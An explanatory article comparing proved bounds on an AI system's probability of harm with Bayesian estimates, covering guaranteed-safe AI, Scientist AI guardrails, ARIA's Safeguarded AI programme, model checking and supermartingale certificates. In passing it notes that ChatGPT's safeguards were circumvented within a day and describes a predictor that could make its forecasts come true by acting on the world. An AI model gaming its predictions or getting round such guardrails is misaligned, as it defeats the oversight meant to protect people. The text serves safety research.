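# Proved limits on the probability of harm and Bayesian estimates of it: how the two differ as assurance for AI systems

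## What are the two kinds of harm probability, and who proposed them?

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are two research proposals for quantifying the risk that an AI system causes harm. Guaranteed-safe AI would supply a mathematical proof that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit. Scientist AI would estimate that probability, using what it has learned from data, and block any action if the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, co-wrote the main paper on each. Both proposals produce a percentage, but the two percentages don't mean quite the same thing, as the example below shows.

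### A warehouse robot

A robot carries pallets along a route of 100 steps. At every step it looks for people with two sensors. Either sensor is enough to stop it in time, so it causes harm only if both fail in the same step. Let H be the event that this happens at least once on the route. The warehouse manager asks two engineers how likely H is, and they give different answers, though neither has made a mistake. One says that harm has probability at most 1% under this model. The other puts the probability at 9%, given the data.

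The 1% comes from a stochastic model, a mathematical description of a process that gives probabilities for what happens next instead of fixing a single outcome. In this model, each sensor fails in 1% of steps, and the failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure does not make the other's more likely. The limit follows from these assumptions by logic alone, as a theorem. Both sensors fail in a given step with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the probability that this happens at some point in 100 steps is at most 100 times that, or 1%. Anyone can check this reasoning without watching the robot, but it does not show whether real sensors fail independently. If dust from a torn sack can blind both at once, the theorem is still true, but the robot's actual probability of harm could be higher than 1%.

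The engineer who answered 9% was thinking of the dust. She considers two theories, or candidate models of the warehouse. In one, the sensors fail independently, as above, and the probability of harm on the route is 1%. In the other, a shared fault such as dust also disables both sensors together in 1% of steps, which raises the probability of harm to 64%. Before any test, she gives the shared-fault theory a probability of 20%, which is her prior. The robot then takes 50 test steps, and the sensors never fail together. The likelihood of a theory is the probability of the data if the theory is true. For this clean record, it is 99.5% with independent failures and 60% with the shared fault. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. The updated probabilities are called the posterior, and the shared-fault theory's is 13%. Averaging 64% and 1%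 with the posterior as weights gives about 9%, the posterior predictive probability of H.

The probability of harm is not 9% under either theory. That figure combines each theory's prediction with how strongly she believes the theory, so a different prior or a longer test would change the figure even if the robot stayed the same.

One common requirement for trusting such a figure is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities she gives them, so that those she gives 9% happen about 9% of the time. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, since the outcome of a single trip can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 9%. Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. If 9% of all routes end in harm, someone who answers 9% for every route is calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish the risk of a dusty aisle from that of a clean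 one.

If the manager tolerates a 1% risk, she would let the robot go based on the proof but keep it parked based on the estimate.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of dangerous AI systems to do on a much larger scale what the engineer with the theorem is doing. They argue that testing alone gives too little assurance. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A million safe miles in a driverless car suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

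Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the AI system's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For the robot, the world model describes how its sensors fail, the specification might be "H has probability at most 1%", and the verifier is whatever produces and checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a very similar example, of a vehicle that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*².

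Their formal statement, Definition 3.1, calls a system guaranteed safe if these components equip it with a quantitative guarantee and three conditions hold:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation.
- The verifier's guarantee takes the form of a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance".
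- The world model covers every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

The engineer's 1% would probably fail this definition, because dust affects safety and her model leaves out her colleague's worry about it. This omission doesn't weaken her proof, but the definition sets requirements for the model as well as the proof, and meeting those for the model takes a different kind of work.

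Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials up to fuzzing, in which an automated tool keeps generating inputs to find one that makes the system fail. From level 6 on, the guarantees rest at least partly on mathematics.

| Level | What the verifier delivers | For the robot |
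|---|---|---|
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would be correct if it ran forever | Simulated trips, whose share of harmful ones approaches the model's true figure as their number grows without end |
| 7 | The same, plus a search that looks inside the system and tries the most worrying cases first | Simulated trips that begin with conditions likely to cause a double failure |
| 8 | The same, plus a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite run | Simulated trips with a known margin of error at the point where they stop |
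| 9 | A sound bound: a number proved to be at least as large as the probability of harm under the model | A proof that H has probability at most 1% |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same proof in one line: 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

A Level 6 guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies only to the value the estimate approaches as computing time grows without limit. If the computer stops after an hour, the estimate may be too high or too low, and the guarantee doesn't limit the error. A sound bound can be far too high, but under its model it cannot be too low.

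Dalrymple and colleagues are content with a level 9 proof rather than level 10, even if no human could follow it, provided that a simple program can check it. Proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, and a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker. It needs a certificate, a mathematical object that records why the bound holds. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guarantees at the upper levels currently take a great deal of specialised labour, even for relatively simple properties of software, and they hope that AI systems will take over much of it.

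Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10 on the scale, but under Definition 3.1 an asymptotic guarantee is enough, and a verifier at level 6 or 7 can give one. The family therefore includes approaches without strong guarantees, despite its name.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI companies are building agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, when nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour. They propose instead Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. It has a world model that generates theories to account for the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their own uncertainty to guard against overconfident predictions.

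Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI's harm probabilities in a guardrail, a check on another AI system that, unlike Scientist AI, takes actions. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI computes the probability of various harms that could follow, and the guardrail allows or blocks the action according to how much risk people have decided to tolerate. Like the engineer's 9%, this probability combines many theories, weighted by how well they explain the data, and no theorem guarantees that it is above the true risk. Bengio and colleagues claim that their training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power makes the trained system more likely to come close to it, which is an argument about the limit, similar to level 6.

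LawZero, the organisation through which Bengio now pursues the idea, has since made the design more specific. *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a central component called the Predictor, or Q, which takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model computes the probability of the next words, which can be high even when the resulting sentence is false, because people write many false sentences. LawZero therefore sorts the training data. Direct measurements, proven mathematics and the outputs of executed code enter as facts. Everything else enters as a record that a particular person or source made a statement, and the Predictor has to estimate whether that statement is true.

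A second rule is that the training signal may not depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor gives its output. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts the result of his own match. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting defeat and then playing badly. By this argument, a Predictor that is never rewarded for the effects of its forecasts has no incentive to make those forecasts come true.

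LawZero also applies the guardrail to the Predictor's own answers. Before the system releases a probability, it estimates how likely an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful would be with and without the release. If the release would add more risk than a set threshold allows, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and the system declines to answer. These numbers are made up. Calibrating the Predictor is still a training goal, and LawZero's account includes no measurements of how well calibrated it is.

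### Where the proposals overlap

Proof and Bayesian estimation both appear in the work on guaranteed-safe AI and in the work on Scientist AI. Bengio is a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, which names his 2024 Bayesian agenda as a central example of the guaranteed-safe family. Definition 3.1 of the paper allows a distribution over world models in place of a single one, and a posterior over theories is such a distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how a neural network could learn to approximate this posterior, and they expect the approximation to converge to the true posterior as the network and its training grow. LawZero, in turn, reports a safety result that bounds the probability of training a "dangerous Predictor", but this result does not limit the probability of H for a given action.

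The two kinds of harm probability are a sound bound, which a verifier produces at level 9, and an estimate that is correct only in the limit, which an inference procedure produces at level 6. One research programme funded work on bounds, expanded its plans to include estimates, and then changed course again.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed-safe paper, became director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. In February 2024 he published the programme's thesis, which set out its aims. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed specifications. One such specification would cap the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

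The machine-learning part of the programme originally aimed at sound bounds. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) widened it to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they incorporate adversarial training. He placed the new scope at levels 7 to 9 of the verifier scale. Plain approximate inference with neural networks counted as level 6. To reach level 7, developers would combine it with a search for the worst case among all the behaviours that the world model leaves open. The search matters when the model is nondeterministic, meaning it lists what, say, a warehouse worker might do without giving probabilities.

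Dalrymple was unsure whether AI systems could find enough proofs, so he also allowed a certificate to be the recorded trace of a randomised inference algorithm. A checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source and that the algorithm followed its rules. Such a trace shows that the estimate came from a sound method, run correctly, but the true probability could still be higher than the estimate.

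ARIA never built that machine-learning part. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He had already come to think it more likely than not that every applicant for the £18 million award would fail.

A new programme director, Nora Ammann, wrote the second version of the thesis, from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. A further reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. She still gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, as an example of a specification.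 As evidence that a specification has been met, she lists proof-style certificates but not the inference traces of 2024. She comes closest to a Bayesian estimate when discussing scientific modelling, for instance of epidemics, where she thinks uncertainty about causes may shift the aim of verification from correctness to consistency.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 with a budget of £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is accepting applications on a rolling basis from teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that hold under stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate red team will then attack the results. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists that call at £20 million. Theoretical research on probabilistic limits also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active University of Birmingham project on supermartingale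 certificates, which are one of the main tools for proving that a random process avoids unsafe states.

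## How is an upper limit on harm proved inside a stochastic model?

The engineer who answered 1% needed only one line of arithmetic because her model is small. For larger models, engineers reason in much the same way but use software for most of the work, and they usually start by writing the model as a Markov chain. This is a set of states with a probability for each move between them, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. The robot's chain has 102 states, one for each number of steps left, from 100 down to 0, and one for harm. With *k* steps left, the robot moves to the harm state with probability 0.0001 and to the state with *k* − 1 steps left with probability 0.9999. Once it reaches harm or the end of the route, it stays there.

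A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A strategy is a rule for picking actions, and fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The choices may be those of the robot's controller or of a nearby person whose behaviour nobody can assign probabilities to.

Probabilistic model checking is the use of software to work out whether such a model has a stated property. Engineers write the property in a formal language. One of these is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Dalrymple and colleagues mention as a possible language for safety specifications. The robot's specification is short:

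P≤0.01 [ F harm ]

F means "at some point in the future", so the formula is true of a state if the probability of ever reaching harm from that state is at most 1%. In an MDP, this must be true under every strategy.

### Solving for the probability

Let *x*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching harm from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is the harm state. Otherwise it is the average of *x* over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

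*x*(*s*) = Σ P(*s*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′)

For the robot with *k* steps left, this becomes *x*(*k*) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 · *x*(*k* − 1).

There is one such equation per state, but the equations have more than one solution. The robot stays where it is at the end of the route, so the equation there is *x*(0) = *x*(0), which is true of any number. Setting every *x* to 1 solves the whole system, though it would mean that harm is certain. The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, which has *x*(0) = 0. This gives *x*(*k*) = 1 − 0.9999^*k*, so the exact risk of the 100-step route is about 0.995%. In an MDP, each *x* equals the largest average that any available action gives, since an upper limit on harm must hold even for the worst choice.

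PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, read a compact description of a model, list its states and solve the equations. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), both used a method called value iteration by default. It starts with 0 for every state except harm, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equations to get new ones, and repeats. After *n* rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching harm within *n* steps. The values therefore rise towards the true probabilities and never exceed them.

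The program usually stops once a round changes the values by less than some tolerance, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. If the tolerance for the warehouse robot is 0.001, the program stops after the first round, which raises the robot's value only from 0 to 0.0001. It then reports a risk of 0.01%, about a hundredth of the correct figure.

A smaller tolerance would fix this case, but no tolerance works for every model. For example, a second robot might patrol until it either causes harm or breaks down for good. If each event has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in each step, harm comes first with probability 50%. With a tolerance of one in a million, value iteration stops after the first round and returns a probability of harm of 0.00005%. This is the worst kind of error for a safety case because it understates the risk.

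Errors like this seem to be rare in practice. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that value iteration came within the requested tolerance on most case studies up to then. But success on most case studies does not prove that a particular result is within tolerance, and model checkers lacked a sound stopping rule for a surprisingly long time. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) dates the discovery of one to only a few years earlier.

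### Interval iteration

Interval iteration, which came out of that discovery, adds a second sequence of values that starts at 1 for every state except those from which harm is plainly impossible. The program applies the same equations to these values, which fall from round to round but never drop below the true probabilities. These probabilities always lie between the two sequences, so the program can safely stop when the gap is small enough.

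For the patrolling robot, the gap after *n* rounds is 0.999999^*n*. It takes nearly 14 million rounds to shrink to one millionth, but the answer is then within a millionth of 50%. If someone stops the program early, the upper value is still a sound bound, though it may be loose.

The upper sequence can get stuck, however. Suppose a robot can either set off on its route or shuttle indefinitely between two charging points. The first charging point's value is the larger of the route's value and the second point's value, and the second point's value equals the first's. If both start at 1, they stay at 1, however safe the route is. Interval iteration therefore begins by merging each such group of states into one and removing the loop. In the remaining model, every strategy eventually ends in harm or in a safe final state, so the two sequences converge to the same value.

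Rounding can also make a bound invalid, since a computer that rounds each result to the nearest number it can store may push an upper value below the true one. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) always round the lower values down and the upper values up. They also prove that their low-level code returns valid bounds, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof. One of their reasons for verifying the code is that a published algorithm, supposedly a sound replacement for value iteration, had a gap in its pseudocode that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

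### The supermartingale certificate

Verifying the whole program is one way to gain trust in its answer. Another is to have the program hand over a certificate that something much simpler can check. For an upper limit on harm, the certificate is a function *V* that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 on every harmful state.
- From any state, the average value of *V* after one step is no higher than its value now.

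If all three hold, the probability of harm from state *s* is at most *V*(*s*).

The third condition makes *V* a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises in expectation. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if he plays only fair or unfavourable games. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a non-negative supermartingale starts at *M*, the probability that it ever reaches *c* or more is at most *M*/*c*, for any positive number *c*. So if the gambler starts with £1 and can't go into debt, he has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100.

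Suppose the gambler plays for at most *n* rounds and stops early if his money reaches *c*. Stopping early can't turn unfavourable games into favourable ones, so on average he still ends with at most *M*. Let *q* be the probability that he reaches *c* within those rounds. He ends with at least *c* if he reaches it, and never with less than zero, so on average he ends with at least *q* × *c*. Hence *q* × *c* is at most *M*, and *q* is at most *M*/*c*. This holds for every *n*, so the same limit applies to his chance of ever reaching *c*.

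The value of *V* starts at *V*(*s*) and can change as the process moves from state to state. If the process reaches harm, *V* is at least 1 there. By Ville's inequality with *c* = 1, the probability that *V* is ever at least 1 is no more than *V*(*s*), so the probability of harm is also no more than *V*(*s*).

For the robot, let *V* be 0.0001 × *k* when *k* steps are left, and 1 in the harm state. The first two conditions are obvious. The third takes one line, with the average after the next step on the left and the current value on the right:

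0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.0001(*k* − 1) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001(*k* − 1) = 0.0001*k*

*V* is 0 from the end of the route onward. At the start it is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, so the probability of H is at most 1%.

This certificate's limit is very close to the exact risk of 0.995% on a short route, but far above the exact risk on a long one. For 10,000 steps, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative, while the exact risk is about 63%. The exact probabilities also meet the three conditions, so they form a better certificate. The same is true of every finite Markov chain or MDP, so any true limit on harm has a certificate, though it may be hard to find.

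A failed check doesn't show that the claimed limit is false. Suppose someone proposes *V* = 0.01 for every number of steps left. This is a true upper limit, because the risk never exceeds 0.995%. But the checker has to reject the certificate, because *V* must be at least as large as its average after one step, and that average is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.010099, slightly more than 0.01.

### Proofs that cover a set of behaviours

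So far, the model has included no choices. Suppose a worker can dim the lights in any step, and in dim light each sensor fails 2% of the time, still independently of the other. The probability that both fail in that step then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The engineer doesn't know how often the worker will dim the lights, so instead of guessing a probability, she can make the model nondeterministic by listing the two options, dimming the lights or not. The model is then an MDP in which the worker picks the action.

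The third condition must now hold for each action separately. *V* = 0.0004 × *k* satisfies this condition in dim light by the same algebra as before, and by a wider margin in bright light. The limit on harm is therefore 4% whatever the worker does, whether he dims the lights in every step, tosses a coin, or dims them only after one sensor has failed. Plans fixed in advance alone number 2^100, which is more than 10^30, but the checker needs only 200 comparisons, one for each action in each of the 100 states where the robot still has steps left.

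The engineer can prove a lower limit if she knows, say, that the light switch has a timer that allows at most 10 dim steps per route. She adds the number of dim steps still available, *j*, to the description of each state, and uses *V* = 0.0001*k* + 0.0003*j*. A dim step adds 0.0004 to the risk and lowers both *k* and *j* by one, so *V* falls by 0.0004 too. A bright step adds 0.0001 and lowers only *k*, so *V* falls by 0.0001. The limit at the start of the route is 0.01 + 0.003, or 1.3%, and it holds however likely the worker is to touch the switch.

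Dalrymple and colleagues would like to model people this way, by listing what they might do. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, because such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. A list can remain readable, but a long one leads to a high limit. If it includes a worker who throws a cloth over both sensors, the proof can't give a limit below 100%. A shorter list can give a lower limit, but the proof doesn't cover anything the engineer left off it.

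### How large a model can be

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, added certificates to Storm. Their certificate for an upper limit on harm is the finite version of the one above. It gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and applying the reachability equations must not increase any of these numbers. The checker applies the equations once and compares the results with the original numbers, even if finding those numbers took millions of rounds. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates give correct bounds, and they built a verified checker that uses exact fractions.

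They tried two main ways of producing the certificates. One solves the equations in exact arithmetic, and the other uses interval iteration with safe rounding and a smoothing step that mixes each new value with the old one. Together, these methods solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems within 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. The check caught many invalid certificates produced by interval iteration with ordinary rounding, and it also helped the team find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

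The table compares their run times with those of Kohlen and colleagues, who verified the solver itself.

| Task | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a certificate (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Up to 100,000 | Usually under a minute |
| Producing a certificate (Chatterjee and colleagues) | More than 10 million | Usually no result within 15 minutes |
| Checking it with the verified checker (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Up to about 100,000 | A few seconds |
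| Checking it with the verified checker (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Up to about 1 million | Usually under 30 seconds |
| Verified interval iteration, without a certificate (Kohlen and colleagues) | 1 million to 100 million | Under 10 minutes on all 49 problems |

The much better result in the last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Kohlen and colleagues timed only the iteration, whereas the certificate times include building the model. Their verified code ran about as fast as the unverified versions they compared it with, which is impressive because verified programs are often far slower.

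Producing certificates also adds only moderately to computing time. When Chatterjee and colleagues used exact arithmetic, producing a certificate typically took no more than twice as long as solving the problem without one. With interval iteration, it took 1.5 to 4 times as long. However, the benchmarks favour models of manageable size, because most were limited to models that Storm could build within five minutes. Real systems quickly outgrow that size, since even ten machines that can each be in ten conditions have 10 billion possible states.

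In both projects, unverified software turns the engineer's description into a list of states and probabilities. If the software makes a mistake, the resulting bound can be valid but apply to the wrong model.

### Neural networks as certificates

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states. Ville's inequality still applies, but someone has to find a suitable *V*. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to be that function. A second neural network controls the system under test, and the aim is to prove that the system has at least a required probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region.

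Their certificate uses a different scale. If the required probability is 99%, *V* must be at most 1 where the system starts and at least 100 in the unsafe region. Dividing these values by 100 gives the conditions above, with a limit of 1% at the start. Outside the goal, *V* must fall by at least a fixed amount on average in each step, which rules out the system wandering forever.

One program trains the network and another checks it. The checker can't test infinitely many states, so it divides the space into small cells and tests the centre of each. It covers the rest of each cell using a Lipschitz constant, a proved limit on how steeply the networks and the system's motion can vary. It also divides the range of random disturbances into pieces and assumes the worst value within each, so its estimate of the average of *V* may be too high but never too low. If a cell fails, the checker either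 splits it into smaller cells or returns it to the first program as a counterexample for further training. The proof doesn't depend on good training, because a badly trained network fails the check.

This method takes a lot of computation when the safety requirement is high. For a required probability of 99.9999%, *V* has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting region and the unsafe one, and a function that steep needs very small cells. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of *V* instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In an example with a requirement of 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. By also using tighter estimates of steepness, they could verify requirements as high as 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million runs. All of this assumes that the equations of motion and the distribution of the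 disturbances are known exactly.

Finding certificates is still the main difficulty. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, point out that existing methods based on constrained optimisation scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces. They instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it and often estimates a value function. This function gives the total reward the system can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. They prove that, for a suitable choice of reward and under some conditions on how quickly the system makes progress, subtracting the value function from its largest possible value gives a supermartingale certificate.

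Experiments on a small grid world with finitely many states support the theory. But these certificates are for properties that hold with probability 1, and "the robot never causes harm" does not hold with probability 1 if the risk is 0.995%. To prove a limit of 1%, the engineer still needs a certificate like the ones above.

### The theorem about the robot

Stated in full, the engineer's theorem is conditional. If each sensor fails with probability 0.01 in each of the 100 steps, independently of the other sensor and of all earlier steps, then the probability of H is at most 0.01.

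Besides dust, statistical error could make the "if" part false, because the failure rate of 0.01 probably came from test data. The theorem also doesn't cover harm outside H, such as a pallet falling on someone's foot, or anything that happens after the 100th step. Nor does it assign a probability to its assumptions, which is where the other engineer's 9% starts.

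## How does a Bayesian system compute a posterior probability of harm?

A Bayesian system reaches its probability of harm in the same two steps as the engineer who answered 9%, however many theories it considers. It updates the priors to get the posterior, then uses the posterior to average the theories' harm probabilities:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

P(H | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(H | theory)

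The bar means "given", and P(data) is the sum of P(theory) × P(data | theory) over all the theories.

The engineer had seen 50 test steps. Suppose the robot carries on to 1,000 steps and the sensors still never fail together. Her calculation becomes:

| | Independent failures | Shared fault in 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood of 1,000 clean steps | 90% | 0.004% |
| Prior × likelihood | 72% | 0.0008% |
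| Posterior | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Probability of harm in the next 100 steps | 1.0% | 64% |

The weighted average is 1.0%, about the same as the limit her colleague proved. But this agreement depends as much on her choice of theories as on the data. If a shared fault occurred in 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, the robot would still have about a one-in-three chance of a clean record over 1,000 steps, and a 100-step route would carry a risk of about 10%. She never considered that theory, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero, and no amount of data can raise a prior of zero.

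### A thousand steps without a joint failure

She can avoid this by admitting that she doesn't know how often the sensors fail together. Let *r* be the probability that both fail in a given step, and assume it is the same in every step, whatever happened before. Each value of *r* between 0 and 1 is now a theory. The likelihood of 1,000 clean steps is (1 − *r*)^1000, and the probability of harm in the next 100 steps is 1 − (1 − *r*)^100.

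A uniform prior treats all values of *r* as equally plausible, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. To find the probability that the next 100 steps are also clean, she averages (1 − *r*)^100 over this posterior, which means dividing the area under (1 − *r*)^1100 by the area under (1 − *r*)^1000. The areas are 1/1101 and 1/1001, so this probability is 1001/1101. The posterior predictive probability of harm is therefore 100/1101, or about 9.1%, which is close to her original 9% only by coincidence.

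Another standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(*r*(1 − *r*)). Its appeal is that, unlike the uniform prior, it gives the same answer however the engineer expresses the unknown. If she put a uniform prior on the 100-step risk instead of on *r*, her estimate would be 1/12, or 8.3%. With the Jeffreys prior, the same 1,000 clean steps give about 4.7%.

Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but they assign different probabilities to small failure rates. The uniform prior gives a probability of 0.1% to *r* being below 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives it 2%. In effect, the uniform prior adds one imaginary joint failure to the record and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. After *f* failures in *n* steps, the average value of *r* is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2) under the uniform prior and (*f* + ½)/(*n* + 1) under the Jeffreys prior. If *f* is zero, only the imaginary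 failures are left in the numerator, so the average under the uniform prior is about twice the average under the Jeffreys prior.

| Joint failures in the test | Risk in next 100 steps, uniform prior | Risk in next 100 steps, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 steps | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 0 in 10,000 steps | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| 10 in 10,000 steps | 10.4% | 9.9% |

A longer clean record lowers both estimates and shrinks the gap between them, but the estimate from the uniform prior stays about twice the one from the Jeffreys prior. Their ratio gets close to 1 only once the robot has had some real failures, which soon outweigh the imaginary ones in the priors. This is a problem for safety work, where engineers hope never to see the event they are estimating. A manager who tolerates a 1% risk would need about 9,900 clean steps under the uniform prior but only about 4,900 under the Jeffreys prior.

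*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on estimating the rate of something that has not yet happened, warns that supposedly uninformative priors can give conflicting results. It also warns against using a pessimistic figure to be safe. One common figure comes from the Rule of Three, which says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, its rate is at most 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the robot's 1,000 clean steps, this limit is 0.3% per step. Treating it as the actual rate gives a risk of 26% over 100 steps, which might persuade the manager to use a more dangerous forklift instead. The paper recommends putting all available information into the prior. For example, if an identical robot had already completed 9,000 clean steps, the engineer could add them to her 1,000, and the uniform prior would then give a risk of 0.99% over 100 steps. She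 would still have to judge whether the other robot was similar enough.

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would set its prior by a general rule that favours simple theories. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory that takes 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. If the original shared-fault theory needed 10 more bits than its rival, because it has to describe the dust as well as the sensors, the estimated risk after 50 clean steps would be about 1% instead of 9%. A preference for simplicity is reasonable in science, but here it would lower the system's estimate of the risk from a complicated hazard. The number of extra bits also depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

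### The ideal posterior, P_n

The robot's theories differ in a single number, whereas Scientist AI would need theories about almost anything people might ask. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define what such a system should ideally compute. They start with a vast set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which is either true or false. A theory is a causal model, a program that can take any statement and give a rule for how its truth depends on other statements and on chance. The prior, P_0, gives every causal model a probability above zero. The dataset, D_n, is a list of *n* statements observed to be true, and the target is the posterior given that list:

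P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

For any statements *x* and *y*, P_n(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is true if *x* is, averaged over all the causal models. The calculation is the same as the engineer's, but there are far too many causal models for any computer to finish it. The neural network Q therefore learns to approximate P_n, which introduces its own errors.

Bengio and colleagues call P_n honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the set of models, not on what anyone would like to happen. It can still be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are too few or no model in the set is correct.

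### Separating claims from facts

The observations in D_n have to be true, so LawZero would record most text only as claims. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The observed fact is that the society published this in 2025. That the Earth accelerates this way is a separate statement, and its posterior should be close to zero because it conflicts with most other data.

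Suppose a sensor manufacturer's brochure states that its sensors have no shared faults. If a system took this as a fact, it would reject the shared-fault theory outright. A system that records only that the manufacturer made the claim has to estimate how likely the manufacturer would be to make it with and without a shared fault. Suppose those probabilities are 60% with a shared fault and 90% without one. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of a shared fault from 20% to 14%. If the claim came instead from a testing laboratory that would make it only 5% of the time when there was a fault, and still 90% of the time when there wasn't, the probability would fall to 1.4%. The records include the source, place and date of each claim so that the system can learn which sources to trust.

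When someone has claimed *x*, Bengio and colleagues also require the system to consider "*x* is true" as one possible cause of the claim, alongside others such as the speaker's motives. This gives it practice in estimating whether claims are true, even in fields with few direct measurements. They expect the facts behind claims to become central to its theories because one fact can explain many separate claims.

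That expectation is an assumption, and so is the idea that "*x* is true" will keep its ordinary meaning in those fields. A system might instead learn to treat the phrase as "most people would say *x*", and its harm estimates would then reflect popular opinion about danger. Bengio and colleagues propose tests for this, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased. They have specified what the sorting of claims and facts must achieve but have not yet supplied an algorithm for it.

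### Harm as a statement

The designers choose a statement H that describes the harm, which can be in ordinary language, and the system estimates the probability that H is true, as it would for any other statement. They don't need to settle every question about H's meaning first. If H is "the robot hurts someone on its route", one reading might cover only injuries that need treatment and another any bump. Suppose the system gives these readings probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the robot has a 1% chance of causing an injury that needs treatment and a 20% chance of bumping into someone. Averaging over the readings as well as the theories gives a harm probability of 6.7%.

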